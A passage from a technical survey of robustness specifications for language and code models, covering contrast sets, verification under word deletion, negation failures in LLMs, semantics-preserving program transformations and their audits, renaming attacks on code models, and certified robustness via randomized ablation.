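The definition also depends on an oracle, which nobody can compute. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska offer two ways to handle this. A template comes with its label, so no one needs to judge the sentences it generates. For freer variation, a language model can propose sentences and people can act as the oracle by checking them. In either case, someone has to decide that the sentence belongs to the task and supply the right answer, because p′ cannot be computed without that answer.

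Their templates show that this is not trivial even for simple sentences. One template, "This [thriller] movie is not [extremely] [boring]", is labelled "positive". Many readers would take that as faint praise at best, so some of the networks' errors on negation may be on sentences that people would hesitate over too. Both sarcasm templates printed in the paper are labelled "negative". If the others are as well, a network that always answered "negative" would score 100% on sarcasm.

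Templates cover few of the ways people write. The three phenomena exclude nested negation and anything that requires outside knowledge, such as "This movie is another Vietnam". La Malfa and Kwiatkowska defend their templates by testing BERT on sentences that Barnes and colleagues had collected from existing datasets. BERT scored 86% on negation, 60% on mixed sentiment and 71% on sarcasm, which they consider comparable to its 79%, 70% and 85% on the templates. The agreement is loose, since sarcasm was easiest on the templates but negation was easiest on the collected sentences. The ordinary fully connected networks scored 40% on negation templates and 63% on collected negations, so the choice of sentences can determine whether a network appears worse or better than chance.

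### Contrast sets

A model that gives every input the same answer satisfies every specification in which the answer must not change. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about its own tests, on which a model that produced generic text would appear perfectly stable. Specifications that require a change rule out such models. In the simplest form, A(x) is a set of edits that alter the right answer, and the model must satisfy

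f(x′) ≠ f(x) for every x′ in A(x)

If the new right answer y′ is known, the specification can require f(x′) = y′ instead, which is stronger when there are more than two possible answers.

Contrast sets are the best-known specifications of this second kind. Gardner and colleagues define a contrast set as a sample of inputs close to a test input, together with their correct answers. Experts on each dataset made these sets by editing test inputs by hand, usually so that the correct answer changed. Most edits took one to three minutes, so 1,000 examples took one person roughly a week. The experts did not look at any model's answers while editing, because the examples might then have reflected that model's weaknesses.

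A model is consistent on a contrast set if it gets the original and every edited version right. Like a certificate, consistency is a requirement on every input in a set, but here the set has only a handful of inputs. BERT's accuracy on IMDB film reviews was 93.8% on the original test set and 84.2% on the edited reviews, and it was consistent on 77.8% of the contrast sets. People scored 94.3% on a sample of the originals and 93.9% on a sample of the edited reviews, so the edited reviews were not harder to understand.

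Accuracy fell on all ten datasets, by 5 to 26 percentage points. The most revealing result came from a program that analyses sentence structure. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the last four words describe the talks. In the edited version, "They demanded talks with great urgency", the last three describe how they demanded them. The program was right on 64.7% of the original sentences and 46.0% of the edited ones. If its errors had been independent, it would have got both versions right about 30% of the time, but it did so only 17.3% of the time. Gardner and colleagues conclude that it behaved much like a program that always attaches the ending to the same word in both versions, and so gets exactly one of each pair right.

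Testers now combine edits that must change a model's output with edits that must leave it the same. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) tests judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. A judge must change its verdict when an answer is rewritten to clearly break the grading rules, but keep it when the answer is only paraphrased or reformatted. A judge that never changes its verdict, or changes it after every edit, can't pass both tests.

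### Deleting words and the model's confidence

Contrast sets require someone to write the edits. Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, found a required response that a program can check over all possible deletions. If someone removes words from a text, the model should not become more confident in its answer. Let ŷ be the model's answer for the text x. The specification is

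P(ŷ | x⁻) ≤ P(ŷ | x) for every x⁻ obtained by deleting words from x

One test task was SNLI, in which a model compares a premise with a hypothesis. For the premise "A little boy in a blue shirt holding a toy" and the hypothesis "A boy dressed in blue holds a toy", the model was 86.4% confident of entailment. Deleting some of the premise's words raised its confidence to 91.9%. For a fifth of the test examples, a search could delete at least 78% of the premise without lowering the model's confidence. A model that stays this confident with so little of the premise is probably relying on superficial cues.

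The number of possible deletions doubles with each additional word, so Welbl and colleagues used interval bounds. Their network uses attention, which combines a sentence's word vectors into weighted averages. Whichever words remain, each coordinate of an average lies between the smallest and largest values of that coordinate among the original words. These ranges form a box, and propagating the bounds through the remaining layers gives an upper limit on the confidence for all shortened premises. If the limit does not exceed the confidence for the full premise, the specification holds.

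The table shows the results on SNLI. The last three columns count only examples that the network also classified correctly. The researchers could check every deletion in sentences of up to 12 tokens.

| Training | Accuracy | Proved | Proved, short sentences | True, short sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.2% | 2.8% | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| On violations found by a search | 76.1% | 5.5% | 5.1% | 31.9% |
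| On interval bounds | 75.5% | 18.4% | 19.3% | 20.7% |

For ordinary training, the exhaustive check confirmed only slightly more examples than the proofs did, so loose bounds do not explain the low figures. The network trained on violations found by a search satisfied the specification on more short sentences than any other network, but its bounds were too loose to prove most of these cases. On MNLI, a more varied dataset for the same task, training on interval bounds raised the proved share from 7.8% to 17.4% but reduced accuracy from 60.0% to 45.0%.

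Welbl and colleagues call the specification conservative because it only requires that confidence not rise when words are deleted. A stricter version would require confidence to fall steadily as more words are deleted, a form of monotonicity. They rejected requiring an exact change because deleting "not" may matter far more than deleting "the". They concede that removing "somewhat" from a premise that a man is somewhat tired can justify more confidence that he is tired, but such words are rare in their datasets.

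The specification has no tolerance, so it is stricter than this description suggests. Deleting an irrelevant "the" may raise the confidence from 86.40% to 86.41%, which counts as a violation although nothing has gone wrong. The share of examples that violate the specification therefore overstates how often a model ignores most of the text. A small allowance, like τ in semantic robustness, would separate these harmless increases from cases where the model does ignore most of the text.

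### When training makes a model too stable

Training a model to ignore one kind of change can make it ignore others. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error near an input. A model is too sensitive if its answer changes when the right answer doesn't, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when the right answer changes. They trained a series of digit classifiers, each to withstand larger pixel changes than the last. As this training distance grew, the classifiers agreed less with people on pictures whose right label had changed. Even a network trained for a cautious distance of 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on digits altered at a distance of 0.3.

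Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal this, because the standard test data contain few such pictures. Tramèr and colleagues give the number of bright pixels as an example. It should have little to do with whether a digit is an 8, but in this dataset it is a fairly good predictor, and small changes to the pixels hardly affect it. A network can therefore use it to do well on both the accuracy and robustness tests. Similarly, if a collection of reviews contained few negations, a classifier that only counts favourable adjectives could score well on it, but its answer would not change when someone inserted "not".

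Training on shifted and rotated digits forces a network to ignore features that really are irrelevant, and it made networks agree with people more often. But networks trained to withstand large changes still did worse than an undefended network.

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, looked for the same effect in text. One attack replaced words with synonyms and succeeded if the model's answer changed. The other replaced a single word with its antonym and succeeded if the answer stayed the same. In one example, the premise was that employers are still driving. BERT still predicted entailment with 99.5% confidence after "employee" replaced "employers" in the hypothesis. The table gives the success rates of both attacks on MNLI, where lower is better.

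| Training | BERT: synonyms | BERT: antonyms | RoBERTa: synonyms | RoBERTa: antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% | 30.9% | 55.9% |
| A2T | 21.7% | 56.5% | 19.8% | 56.8% |
| SAFER | 10.6% | 63.3% | 10.0% | 67.2% |
| Balanced | 25.7% | 34.3% | 27.5% | 33.0% |

Training with SAFER's random synonym replacements made the models much better at ignoring synonyms but worse at noticing antonyms. Their ordinary accuracy fell by less than two points. Chen and colleagues' balanced method trains a model to make the internal vectors of a sentence and its synonym version more similar, and to move those of the antonym version further away. This reduced the success rate of antonym attacks to well below the starting level, but much of the protection against synonyms was lost.

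The trade-off may depend more on the word lists than on robustness itself. Chen and colleagues took their synonyms from the nearest neighbours in GloVe, a set of ordinary word vectors, so some lists may have contained antonyms. If so, SAFER trained the models to ignore antonym swaps. A2T, which also trains against word replacements, reduced synonym attacks by more than a third and left antonym attacks almost unchanged. The antonym results are approximate, because replacing a word with its opposite doesn't always change the right answer. Chen and colleagues point out that changing "great" to "bad" in "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" still leaves a suggestion to go out.

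### Negation in current language models

These tests are still useful for larger models. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". They kept only the cases where the model answered the original question correctly. The same answer must then be wrong for the negated question, so a program can check f(x′) ≠ f(x) without knowing all the right answers to the negated question.

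The models changed their answers in only 29% to 63% of cases. The rate was 48.0% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 60.3% for Claude Sonnet 5, both commercial models but neither its maker's strongest. Between 87% and 98% of the changed answers were of the right type, such as another city, rather than nonsense. People rarely ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a model might treat the "not" as a mistake. That explanation fits less well with the logic puzzles in the test, where GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in 39% of cases on one set and 32% on the other.

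The failures were more frequent when the models were more confident in the original answer. Yoon and colleagues found a likely reason by examining and altering the internal computations of four open models. The word "not" weakens the parts of the network that retrieve the original answer and strengthens others that promote a default answer of the same type, such as "Paris" for capitals. This correction is too weak when the original answer has strong support. When the default answer is also the original answer, the model tends to repeat it. Fine-tuning that required a larger correction for more confident answers reduced the failures, and harmed the models' other abilities less than standard fine-tuning did.

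*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy on statements with the same meaning differed greatly depending on whether they were negated with a prefix such as "un-" or with the word "not". A model can therefore fail both requirements, changing its answer between equivalent negations and keeping it when a negation reverses the meaning. The same paper cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prompt contained a simple negation.

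Models show a related fault on mathematics problems. *ReverseMath* (2026) rewrites a problem so that one of the original unknowns is given and the model must find a different quantity. Models sometimes gave the answer to the original problem instead. In one case, a model correctly calculated the new answer, −1, then rejected it because a length could not be negative and returned to the original answer, 20. Models gave the original answer less often on newer collections of problems, which suggests that some models had memorized the older problems with their answers.

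## Equivalent programs and transformations that preserve behaviour

Equivalence is easier to define for programs than for text, where someone has to judge whether a changed sentence still has the same right answer. Because a computer can run programs, "does the same thing" has an exact meaning. A specification can therefore require a malware detector to give the same output for every program that behaves like the original, but finding those programs is hard.

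### What counts as the same behaviour

Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, define the relation for whole software projects, but it works equally well for single functions. Two programs C and C′ are observationally equivalent, written C ≡ C′, if the following holds on every possible input:

- They return the same value or raise the same exception.
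- They have the same effects outside the program, such as what they print, store or send.
- Either both halt or neither does.

Simpler definitions, such as the one in *HEC* (2025), a paper on checking code transformations, ask only for the same output on every input. The other conditions matter too, as a common rewrite shows. This Python loop adds up the numbers in a list and skips the negative ones:

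```python
for i in range(len(a)):
    if a[i] < 0:
        continue
    total += a[i]
```

A simple conversion to a `while` loop sets the counter before the loop and increases it at the end:

```python
i = 0
while i < len(a):
    if a[i] < 0:
        continue
    total += a[i]
    i += 1
```

Both versions give 8 for the list `[3, 5]`. For `[3, -1, 5]`, the first gives 8, but the second never halts because `continue` skips the line that increases `i`. A tester who tried only lists of positive numbers would not notice the difference.

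The definition ignores running time. *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2024) gives merge sort and insertion sort as an example of different programs that compute the same function. Ignoring running time is reasonable for a malware detector. But a specification based on this relation would be over-inclusive for a model that predicts how long a program will take, since the right answer differs between the two sorts. It would also be over-inclusive for a model that identifies a program's author by its style.

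### Why no algorithm can find every equivalent program

No algorithm can decide, for every pair of programs, whether the two are equivalent. Let P be any program and w any input. Let A be a program that takes a number n, runs P on w for at most n steps, and returns 1 if P has finished by then and 0 otherwise. Let B be a program that always returns 0. A and B are equivalent exactly when P never halts on w, so an algorithm that decided equivalence would also decide whether any program halts on a given input. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

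Rice's theorem (1953) generalizes the result. No algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. "Computes the same function as B" is one of these undecidable properties. *Auto-SPT* (Hooda, Christodorescu and colleagues, 2025) cites the theorem to explain why nobody can build a perfect clone detector, a tool that recognizes whether two pieces of code do the same thing.

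The theorem doesn't prevent an algorithm from settling many particular pairs and answering "don't know" for the rest. Nor does it prevent a program from generating equivalent programs. If T is a list of rewriting rules that never change behaviour, then every member of

S_k(x) = { t_k(… t₂(t₁(x)) …) : each tᵢ is a rule in T }

is equivalent to x. This follows because equivalence is transitive: if x ≡ x′ and x′ ≡ x″, then x ≡ x″. Synonyms lack this property, which is why a chain of them could lead from "good" to "bad". A chain of safe program rewrites stays safe however long it is. *Soliduzz* (2026), a method for testing the compilers of smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain), uses this argument to let later rewrites act on code that earlier ones inserted.

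But such a set always misses some equivalent programs. Small local rewrites such as swapping the branches of an `if` won't turn merge sort into insertion sort, and no list of mechanical rules reaches every equivalent program. If one did, a computer could run P while searching for a chain of rules from A to B, which would exist whenever P never halts. Eventually either P would halt or the search would find a chain, and that would again decide whether P halts.

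### An adversary with k transformations

Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, turned sets of this kind into a training method. Their rules can have parameters, such as a new variable name. Let q be a sequence of k rules with their parameters, and let Qᵏ be the set of all such sequences. The k-adversary looks for the sequence that causes the largest error:

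max over q in Qᵏ of L(w, q(x), y)

Here w stands for the network's weights, y for the right answer, and L for the loss, a measure of error. The robust objective is to choose the weights that minimize the average of this worst loss:

minimize over w: E [ max over q in Qᵏ of L(w, q(x), y) ]

where E is the average over programs x and their right answers y.

Three of the eight rules in the list rename a local variable, a parameter or a field. The others insert dead code (code that never runs), insert a print statement, replace `true` or `false` with an equivalent comparison, unroll a `while` loop by one step, and wrap the program in an error handler that passes every error on.

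The task was to predict a function's name from its body. Consider this function, whose name the model should give as "contains":

```python
def contains(items, target):
    for item in items:
        if item == target:
            return True
    return False
```

An adversary with k = 2 might first replace `True` with a comparison of a string with itself and then insert dead code. Each rule leaves a hole for the adversary to fill, here with "sort" and `count`:

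```python
def contains(items, target):
    if False:
        count = 0
    for item in items:
        if item == target:
            return "sort" == "sort"
    return False
```

Both versions return the same result for every input. For example, both return `True` for the list 3, 5 and the target 5. But a model that relies on individual words now receives "sort" and "count" as input from a function that does neither. The experiments use a vocabulary of 15,000 words, so there are about 225 million ways to fill these two holes.

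Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that finding the worst sequence is PSPACE-hard in general, which most experts believe makes it harder than NP-complete problems. Their program therefore approximates the worst sequence. It tries sequences of rules one by one and chooses the words for each sequence's holes using the network's gradient, which measures how the error responds to small changes in the input. For training, they used only k = 1 and prepared all the rewritten programs in advance, with their holes unfilled.

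They tested two architectures on Java and Python, with 150,000 training functions from each of four datasets. Seq2seq is an LSTM that reads the code as a sequence of word pieces, while code2seq reads paths through the syntax tree, which represents the program's grammatical structure. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of words in the predicted name that are correct with the share of words in the true name that the model found. "Robust" means trained against the adversary with k = 1.

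| Model and data | Training | Unaltered code | k = 1 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seq2seq, Java (java-small) | Ordinary | 37.8 | 23.3 | 11.5 |
| | Robust | 40.7 | 32.0 | 26.3 |
| code2seq, Java (java-small) | Ordinary | 41.4 | 24.6 | 15.5 |
| | Robust | 43.6 | 31.6 | 27.3 |
| seq2seq, Python (CodeSearchNet) | Ordinary | 28.9 | 16.2 | 10.4 |
| | Robust | 36.2 | 32.2 | 29.4 |
| code2seq, Python (CodeSearchNet) | Ordinary | 37.4 | 21.0 | 15.6 |
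| | Robust | 37.3 | 23.8 | 20.6 |

Training against one transformation also improved robustness to five transformations, and it usually improved the score on unaltered code. The gains for code2seq in Python were small. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suspect this is because one edit can change many paths through the syntax tree at once.

These scores don't certify robustness, because the adversary tried only ten random sequences per function out of the 32,768 possible sequences of five rules. Trying 50 lowered the score of one robustly trained network from 29.7 to 27.4, so a complete search would probably find more errors.

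One of the eight rules also breaks the definition of equivalence, because it adds a print statement, which changes the program's output. This rule lowered code2seq's score on the Java data by 10.2 points, more than any other single rule. In one example, adding logging statements changed the model's prediction for a method's name from the correct `indexOfTarget` to `search`. The new prediction is still an error, because logging changes the method's behaviour but not its correct name, so the change is label-preserving for this task.

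### Type inference allows changes in behaviour

*Adversarial Robustness for Code* (Bielik and Vechev, 2020) studies models that predict the type of each expression in a JavaScript or TypeScript program, such as number or string. Its specification includes both changes that preserve the program's behaviour and changes that preserve only the types. Some examples of the first kind are renaming a variable and adding an unused expression. Others, such as changing 2 to 7, "get" to "load" or `true` to `false`, or giving a function an additional argument, preserve only the types.

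In JavaScript, `parseInt("10")` returns 10, while `parseInt("10", 2)` reads the same digits as binary and returns 2. The programs are not equivalent, but both return a number, so the right answer for type inference is the same. A set limited to equivalent programs would be too narrow for this task because it would leave out the second version. A malware detector could not ignore changes that alter behaviour but preserve types, since one of them might introduce a new download address.

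The models may also decline to answer. A model is robust at x, with right type y, if

f(x′) = y or f(x′) = "abstain", for every x′ in S(x)

Five architectures with ordinary training had accuracies between 82.6% and 89.3%, but robustness between 44.9% and 52.4%. The robustness figures come from a search that tried 1,300 changes per prediction, so the true robustness may be lower.

Training on altered programs raised the robustness of one graph-based network from 52.1% to 57.9%. To remove irrelevant input as well, Bielik and Vechev represented each program as a graph and deleted as many kinds of connection as they could without making the predictions noticeably worse. As a result, an edit in a distant part of the program often had no path to the place where the model predicts a type. They also trained several models in sequence. Each model after the first handled the cases on which earlier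 models had abstained, using the types those models had already predicted. Together, these steps gave a robustness of 67.0% and an accuracy of 87.7%.

When the models could abstain, one architecture reached 99.98% robustness, but this figure needs careful interpretation because a model that always abstained would score 100%. This one abstained on about 71% of the unaltered cases and answered 29.3% correctly, and 90% of those correct answers survived every change the search tried. It therefore gave a correct and stable answer in about 26% of all cases. That could still be useful in a programming tool, where a missing suggestion does less harm than a wrong one.

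### An audit of published transformations

Experiments of this kind assume that the rules preserve behaviour. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, checked this assumption for a sample of published rules. They found 94 different transformations in 28 publications. Renaming variables was the most common, appearing in 25 publications, while nine publications converted `for` loops to `while` loops. Nineteen publications shared their code. They selected four of these that offered several transformations for C or C++ and got 39 of the transformations to run.

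They applied each transformation to functions from Devign, a collection of 27,318 C and C++ functions from open-source projects, and read up to 20 of the results. They rejected a transformation if it had changed the behaviour of even one function they read. This ruled out 23 of the 39 transformations, including all those from the NatGen package. Maveli and colleagues had used NatGen to produce the equivalent pairs in a benchmark, but on short Python programs that came with unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's results).

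One faulty rule moved the declaration of a variable into the loop that uses it. The following C code shows this kind of error. The original sets two arrays to zero:

```c
int i;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) a[i] = 0;
for (i = 0; i < m; i++) b[i] = 0;
```

After the change, `i` exists only inside the first loop:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) a[i] = 0;
for (i = 0; i < m; i++) b[i] = 0;
```

The second loop now refers to a variable that doesn't exist, so the program won't compile. The result is worse if the file also has a global variable called `i`, because the program compiles and the second loop overwrites a value that other functions may need. The rule is safe only if nothing outside the loop uses the variable.

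Another tool renamed variables but did not account for the assembly code in some Devign functions. Hort and colleagues suggest the original researchers missed such cases because they worked with different data. Some transformations also depended on their original purpose. For example, those that disguise a program's author sometimes needed a second file whose style they could imitate.

A single failure in 20 functions was enough to reject a rule, so the 23 rejections don't mean that most altered programs were wrong. Some of the 16 remaining rules may still be unsafe, because a rule that breaks 5% of functions has a 36% chance of passing 20 checks if the failures are independent.

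Faulty rewrite rules add programs to the perturbation set that are not equivalent to the original. If a rewrite accidentally removes an array bounds check, a safe function becomes vulnerable, and a vulnerability detector is right to change its answer. An adversary that searches for changed answers will tend to find such cases, so even a rule that rarely fails can distort a worst-case score.

Hort and colleagues applied the 16 remaining rules to two models that detect vulnerable functions. The predictions changed in 49% of cases, about the rate expected if a model's answers for the original and altered functions were unrelated. Faulty rewrites can hardly explain this, because almost two thirds of the variants came from four rules that alter spacing, comments or dead code and applied to every function. The models were weak to begin with, at 64.7% and 61.8% accuracy, compared with about 54%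 for always answering "not vulnerable". Taking a majority vote over a function's variants lowered the better model's accuracy to about 51%.

### Conditions and differential testing

The obvious remedy is to state when each rule applies. Mahmud and colleagues do this for 14 Python transformations, which they use to rewrite whole repositories. Even dead code needs a condition, as this example shows:

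```python
limit = 100

def too_long(text):
    if False:
        limit = 0
    return len(text) > limit
```

The assignment `limit = 0` never runs, but Python treats a name as local throughout a function if the function assigns to it anywhere. The last line therefore looks for a local `limit`, finds no value and raises an error. Without the dead code, the function would use the global value 100. The dead-code rule of Ramakrishnan and colleagues inserts this kind of assignment and lets the adversary choose the name. Mahmud and colleagues use only names that don't occur in the function, and skip functions that inspect their own variables.

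Other conditions concern types. Swapping the two sides of a + b is harmless for numbers, but it changes the result of "ab" + "c" from "abc" to "cab". The program that transforms the code makes this swap only if it can infer that both sides have suitable types. Such conditions make the set smaller, but also less likely to include programs that behave differently from the original.

Mahmud and colleagues checked the rules with differential testing, which runs the same tests on the original and rewritten programs and compares the outcomes. They applied each rule wherever possible in three large Python projects with about 43,000 tests in total. Every test had the same outcome under all 14 rules. They also tested each variant before using it in an experiment. They describe the result as evidence rather than proof, because it depends on what the tests cover.

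One of their own rules, which turns a < b into b > a, shows why that caution is justified. A program might use `read() < read()` to check whether the second of two numbers from a stream is larger. For the stream 1, 2 it evaluates 1 < 2 and gets `True`. After the swap, `read() > read()` evaluates 1 > 2 and gets `False`, because Python evaluates the left side first. Mahmud and colleagues exclude chained comparisons such as a < b < c from this rule, but they don't exclude operands with side effects. Such code is rare, and none of the tests exposed the problem.

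### Transformations written by language models

Writing rules and conditions by hand is slow, and the usual catalogues are narrow. Hooda and colleagues automated the work. Their system, Auto-SPT, has three steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads five Python programs and proposes a transformation that applies to all of them and differs from those already on the list.
2. The model writes 20 versions of a program that carries out the transformation. Auto-SPT runs each on 1,000 sample programs and keeps the one with the best score.
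3. A search combines the transformations over ten rounds. In each round it discards variants that fail their unit tests and keeps the five that a clone detector considers least similar to the original.

The score in the second step is the average of A(x, T(x)) · L(x, T(x)). A is 1 if the transformed program T(x) passes x's unit tests and 0 if it fails. L is the distance the clone detector assigns to the two programs, from 0 for the same behaviour to 1 for different behaviour.

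The 20 new transformations have names such as "Modular Index Obfuscation with Dynamic Range Mapping". Each one changed between 11 and 840 of the 1,000 sample programs without making them fail a test. The next table compares them with four traditional transformations, such as renaming variables and swapping the branches of an `if`. It gives the average distance between the original programs and the worst variants that the search found. A perfect detector would assign a distance of 0.

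| Clone detector | Four traditional rules, written by hand | The same four, written by the model | 20 new rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Arctic Embed | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.93 |

Arctic Embed looks almost perfectly robust when tested with the hand-written rules, but it fails nearly completely with the new ones. An under-inclusive set of transformations can make a detector look more robust than it is, and the first result depended more on which rules were in the set than on the detector.

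However, the higher distances may partly reflect faulty variants. Unit tests are the only check on equivalence, and both the choice of implementation and the search favour variants that the detector scores as different, some of which may behave differently. The generated implementations clearly need checking, since the one for renaming variables changed only 760 of the 1,000 samples without failing a test, while the hand-written one changed 989. An independent audit of the selected variants, like the one by Hort and colleagues, would show how much of the increase is genuine.

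Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust*, derive transformations from the rules of the Rust language instead of from sample programs. Their system, TRUST, gives a language model the official Rust reference in 121 pieces and prompts it for equivalent ways to write each construct and the conditions under which they are equivalent. It then applies each proposed transformation to short programs from programming contests, compiles the results and compares their outputs with those of the originals.

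Of 163 proposed rules, 31 remained after this check and the removal of duplicates. Of the 28 failures the researchers explain, 12 came from misunderstanding closures (functions that can use variables from the surrounding code), 9 produced invalid syntax, 4 changed the scope or binding of a name, and 3 had other causes. After removing further duplicates and trivial changes by hand, the researchers kept 17 rules.

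They used these rules to test six tools that search Rust programs for security flaws, and found 46 faults. None of the inconsistencies they reported was a false alarm, whereas an earlier system with hand-written rules produced six. This supports the final 17 rules, at least on the programs they used. The automatic check may have been less reliable. As an example of a trivial change that passed it, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues mention rewriting `42u32` as `0x42u32`. The prefix `0x` marks a hexadecimal number, so the second value is 66, and unless this is a misprint, a rule that changes numbers passed the check.

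A language model could also judge directly whether two programs are equivalent. Maveli and colleagues tested this in 2024 with open models of up to 34 billion parameters. Their benchmark combines rewrites that should preserve behaviour with small edits that change it, such as replacing + with −. They measured average precision, which is 100% if a model ranks every equivalent pair above all the others and about 42% for a random ranking. The best model, a version of CodeLlama, reached 70.9%, but most scored 51% or less, below the 55.3% achieved by a simple comparison of the programs' characters. Current models are far stronger, but a specification that relies on a model's judgement will still be wrong where the model is wrong.

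### Equivalence checkers and proofs

An equivalence checker tries to prove that two programs agree on every input, not just the ones tested. By Rice's theorem, it can't succeed for every pair, so each checker works for a limited class of programs or sometimes fails to reach an answer. PolyCheck, an earlier tool that *HEC* describes, handles only affine programs, whose loop limits and array positions are linear formulas. According to *HEC*, existing checkers were also sensitive to how the code was written, and none could handle changes to both calculations and control flow at once.

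HEC checks whether two programs are equivalent using equality saturation, which repeatedly applies rewrite rules and stores every form it reaches. It reports the programs as equivalent if the rules can turn one into the other, and it can confirm a long chain of rewrites without being given the steps. But it does not check the rules themselves, so a faulty rule could lead it to accept two programs that behave differently.

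A checker has to examine every variant separately, whereas a proof that a rule is correct covers all programs. Hort and colleagues call for a shared library of transformations with such proofs. For simple rules, such as turning "if c then A else B" into "if not c then B else A", the proof is short. Both versions evaluate c once, before anything else, then run A if c is true and B if it is false. If evaluating c raises an exception or never finishes, the same happens in both. The rule is therefore safe for any c, A and B.

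The proof becomes harder when the condition depends on distant code, as with the global variable `limit`. It also requires an exact mathematical definition of the language, including what information a program can access about its own code. Proving a weaker property can be easier. In *Soliduzz*, each rewrite has to preserve only the values that the test compares and may add unrelated effects elsewhere. A specification for type inference could similarly require only a proof that the types stay the same.

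A correct rule can still be implemented incorrectly. Suppose the condition is `a or b`, and a program carries out the swap by writing `not` in front of it. This gives `not a or b`, which means "(not a) or b". If a and b are both true, the original runs A, but the new condition is also true, so the rewritten program runs B. Mahmud and colleagues avoid this mistake by putting the condition in parentheses before negating it. A proof of the rule alone would not reveal the mistake, because the rule does not cover parentheses.

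## Renamed identifiers: certificates, and tasks in which names matter

Renaming variables, the most common rewrite in the audit by Hort and colleagues, looks like the safest possible change, because a variable's name normally has no effect on what a program does. The general term for such names is identifiers, which also covers the names of parameters, functions and types. A consistent renaming replaces every occurrence of an identifier with the same new name. Take this function:

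```python
def average(values):
    total = sum(values)
    return total / len(values)
```

Changing `total` to `t` in both places has no effect on the result. Changing it to `len` breaks the function, because the last line then tries to call a number as if it were a function. A renaming is safe under three conditions:

- Each new name is legal and doesn't already occur in the program, and no two identifiers get the same new name.
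- No code elsewhere relies on the old name. In Python, another file might contain `average(values=[3, 5])`, which fails if the parameter has a different name.
- The program doesn't look up names while it runs. If the function contained `eval("total")`, which runs the text in quotation marks as code, changing `total` everywhere else would cause an error.

The perturbation set for up to r renamed identifiers is

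R_r(x) = { σ(x) : σ is a safe renaming that changes at most r identifiers }

Researchers usually enforce the first condition and part of the second. In *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) rename only local variables, and they use only new names that don't occur in the code or match a field. These rules don't detect names that a program looks up at run time.

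### Why attacks began with names

Renaming attracted early interest partly because it was convenient. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) chose renaming and dead code because neither needs analysis of what the program does, though they did check that a new name didn't collide with an existing variable. Reordering two statements, by contrast, is safe only if neither depends on the other.

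An attack can also use a network's gradient to choose a new name, which it can't do in the same way to choose two statements to swap. A network typically looks up each name's vector in a table, so Yefet and colleagues represent the choice of name as a list with a 1 for the current name and a 0 for every other name in the vocabulary. The gradient with respect to this list estimates which other name would most increase the score of a chosen wrong answer. Their program makes that replacement, runs the network again, and repeats the step if the answer hasn't changed.

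The main target was code2vec, a network that predicts a Java method's name from its body. It correctly named a sorting method "sort" with 98.54% confidence. After the attack renamed the variable `array` to `ttypes`, the network predicted "contains" with 99.97% confidence. Of the methods code2vec had originally named correctly, it still named only 6.0% correctly when the attack could rename one variable, compared with 34.1% with the same number of randomly chosen names.

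### A bound from hidden names

No search can try every name a programmer could choose. In *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models*, Han, Song and colleagues (2026) offer a certificate called ENBECOME, which they believe is the first for neural models of code. The earlier RS-Del certified malware detectors that read the bytes of executable files. ENBECOME uses randomized smoothing. It makes 100 copies of the code, randomly alters most of the identifiers in each, and takes a majority vote of the model's predictions.

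The bound is easiest to derive if each copy hides identifiers completely. Suppose the code has h identifiers, each copy keeps k of them, and a placeholder replaces the rest. An attacker renames r identifiers. If none of these is among the k that a copy keeps, the original and the attacked code produce the same copy, and the model gives the same answer for both. There are C(h, k) ways to choose which identifiers to keep, and C(h − r, k) of them avoid every renamed one. The share of copies that show at least one renamed identifier is therefore

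β = 1 − C(h − r, k) / C(h, k)

Only these copies can change their vote. If the winning answer had a share p, it keeps at least p − β, so it remains the majority answer if

p − β > 1/2

With ten identifiers of which each copy keeps one, β = 1 − (10 − r)/10 = r/10. A unanimous vote then certifies up to four renamed identifiers, since a fifth could reduce the vote to exactly one half. A vote of 80% certifies two. (In practice p is a lower bound estimated from the sample, so the radius may be smaller.)

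Levine and Feizi (2019) had proved this bound for images in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. Their classifier replaces all but a few pixels with a "null" symbol that differs from every colour. On handwritten digits, keeping 45 of 784 pixels gave a median certified radius of 8 pixels.

Han and colleagues report these results for CodeBERT, a model pretrained on code. The attack column gives the average success rate of three attacks, without and with ENBECOME.

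| Task | Accuracy with ENBECOME | Identifiers per snippet | Average certified radius | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 62.15% | 6.55 | 1.63 | 42.43% → 9.74% |
| Clone detection | 96.72% | 8.20 | 2.39 | 21.51% → 1.33% |

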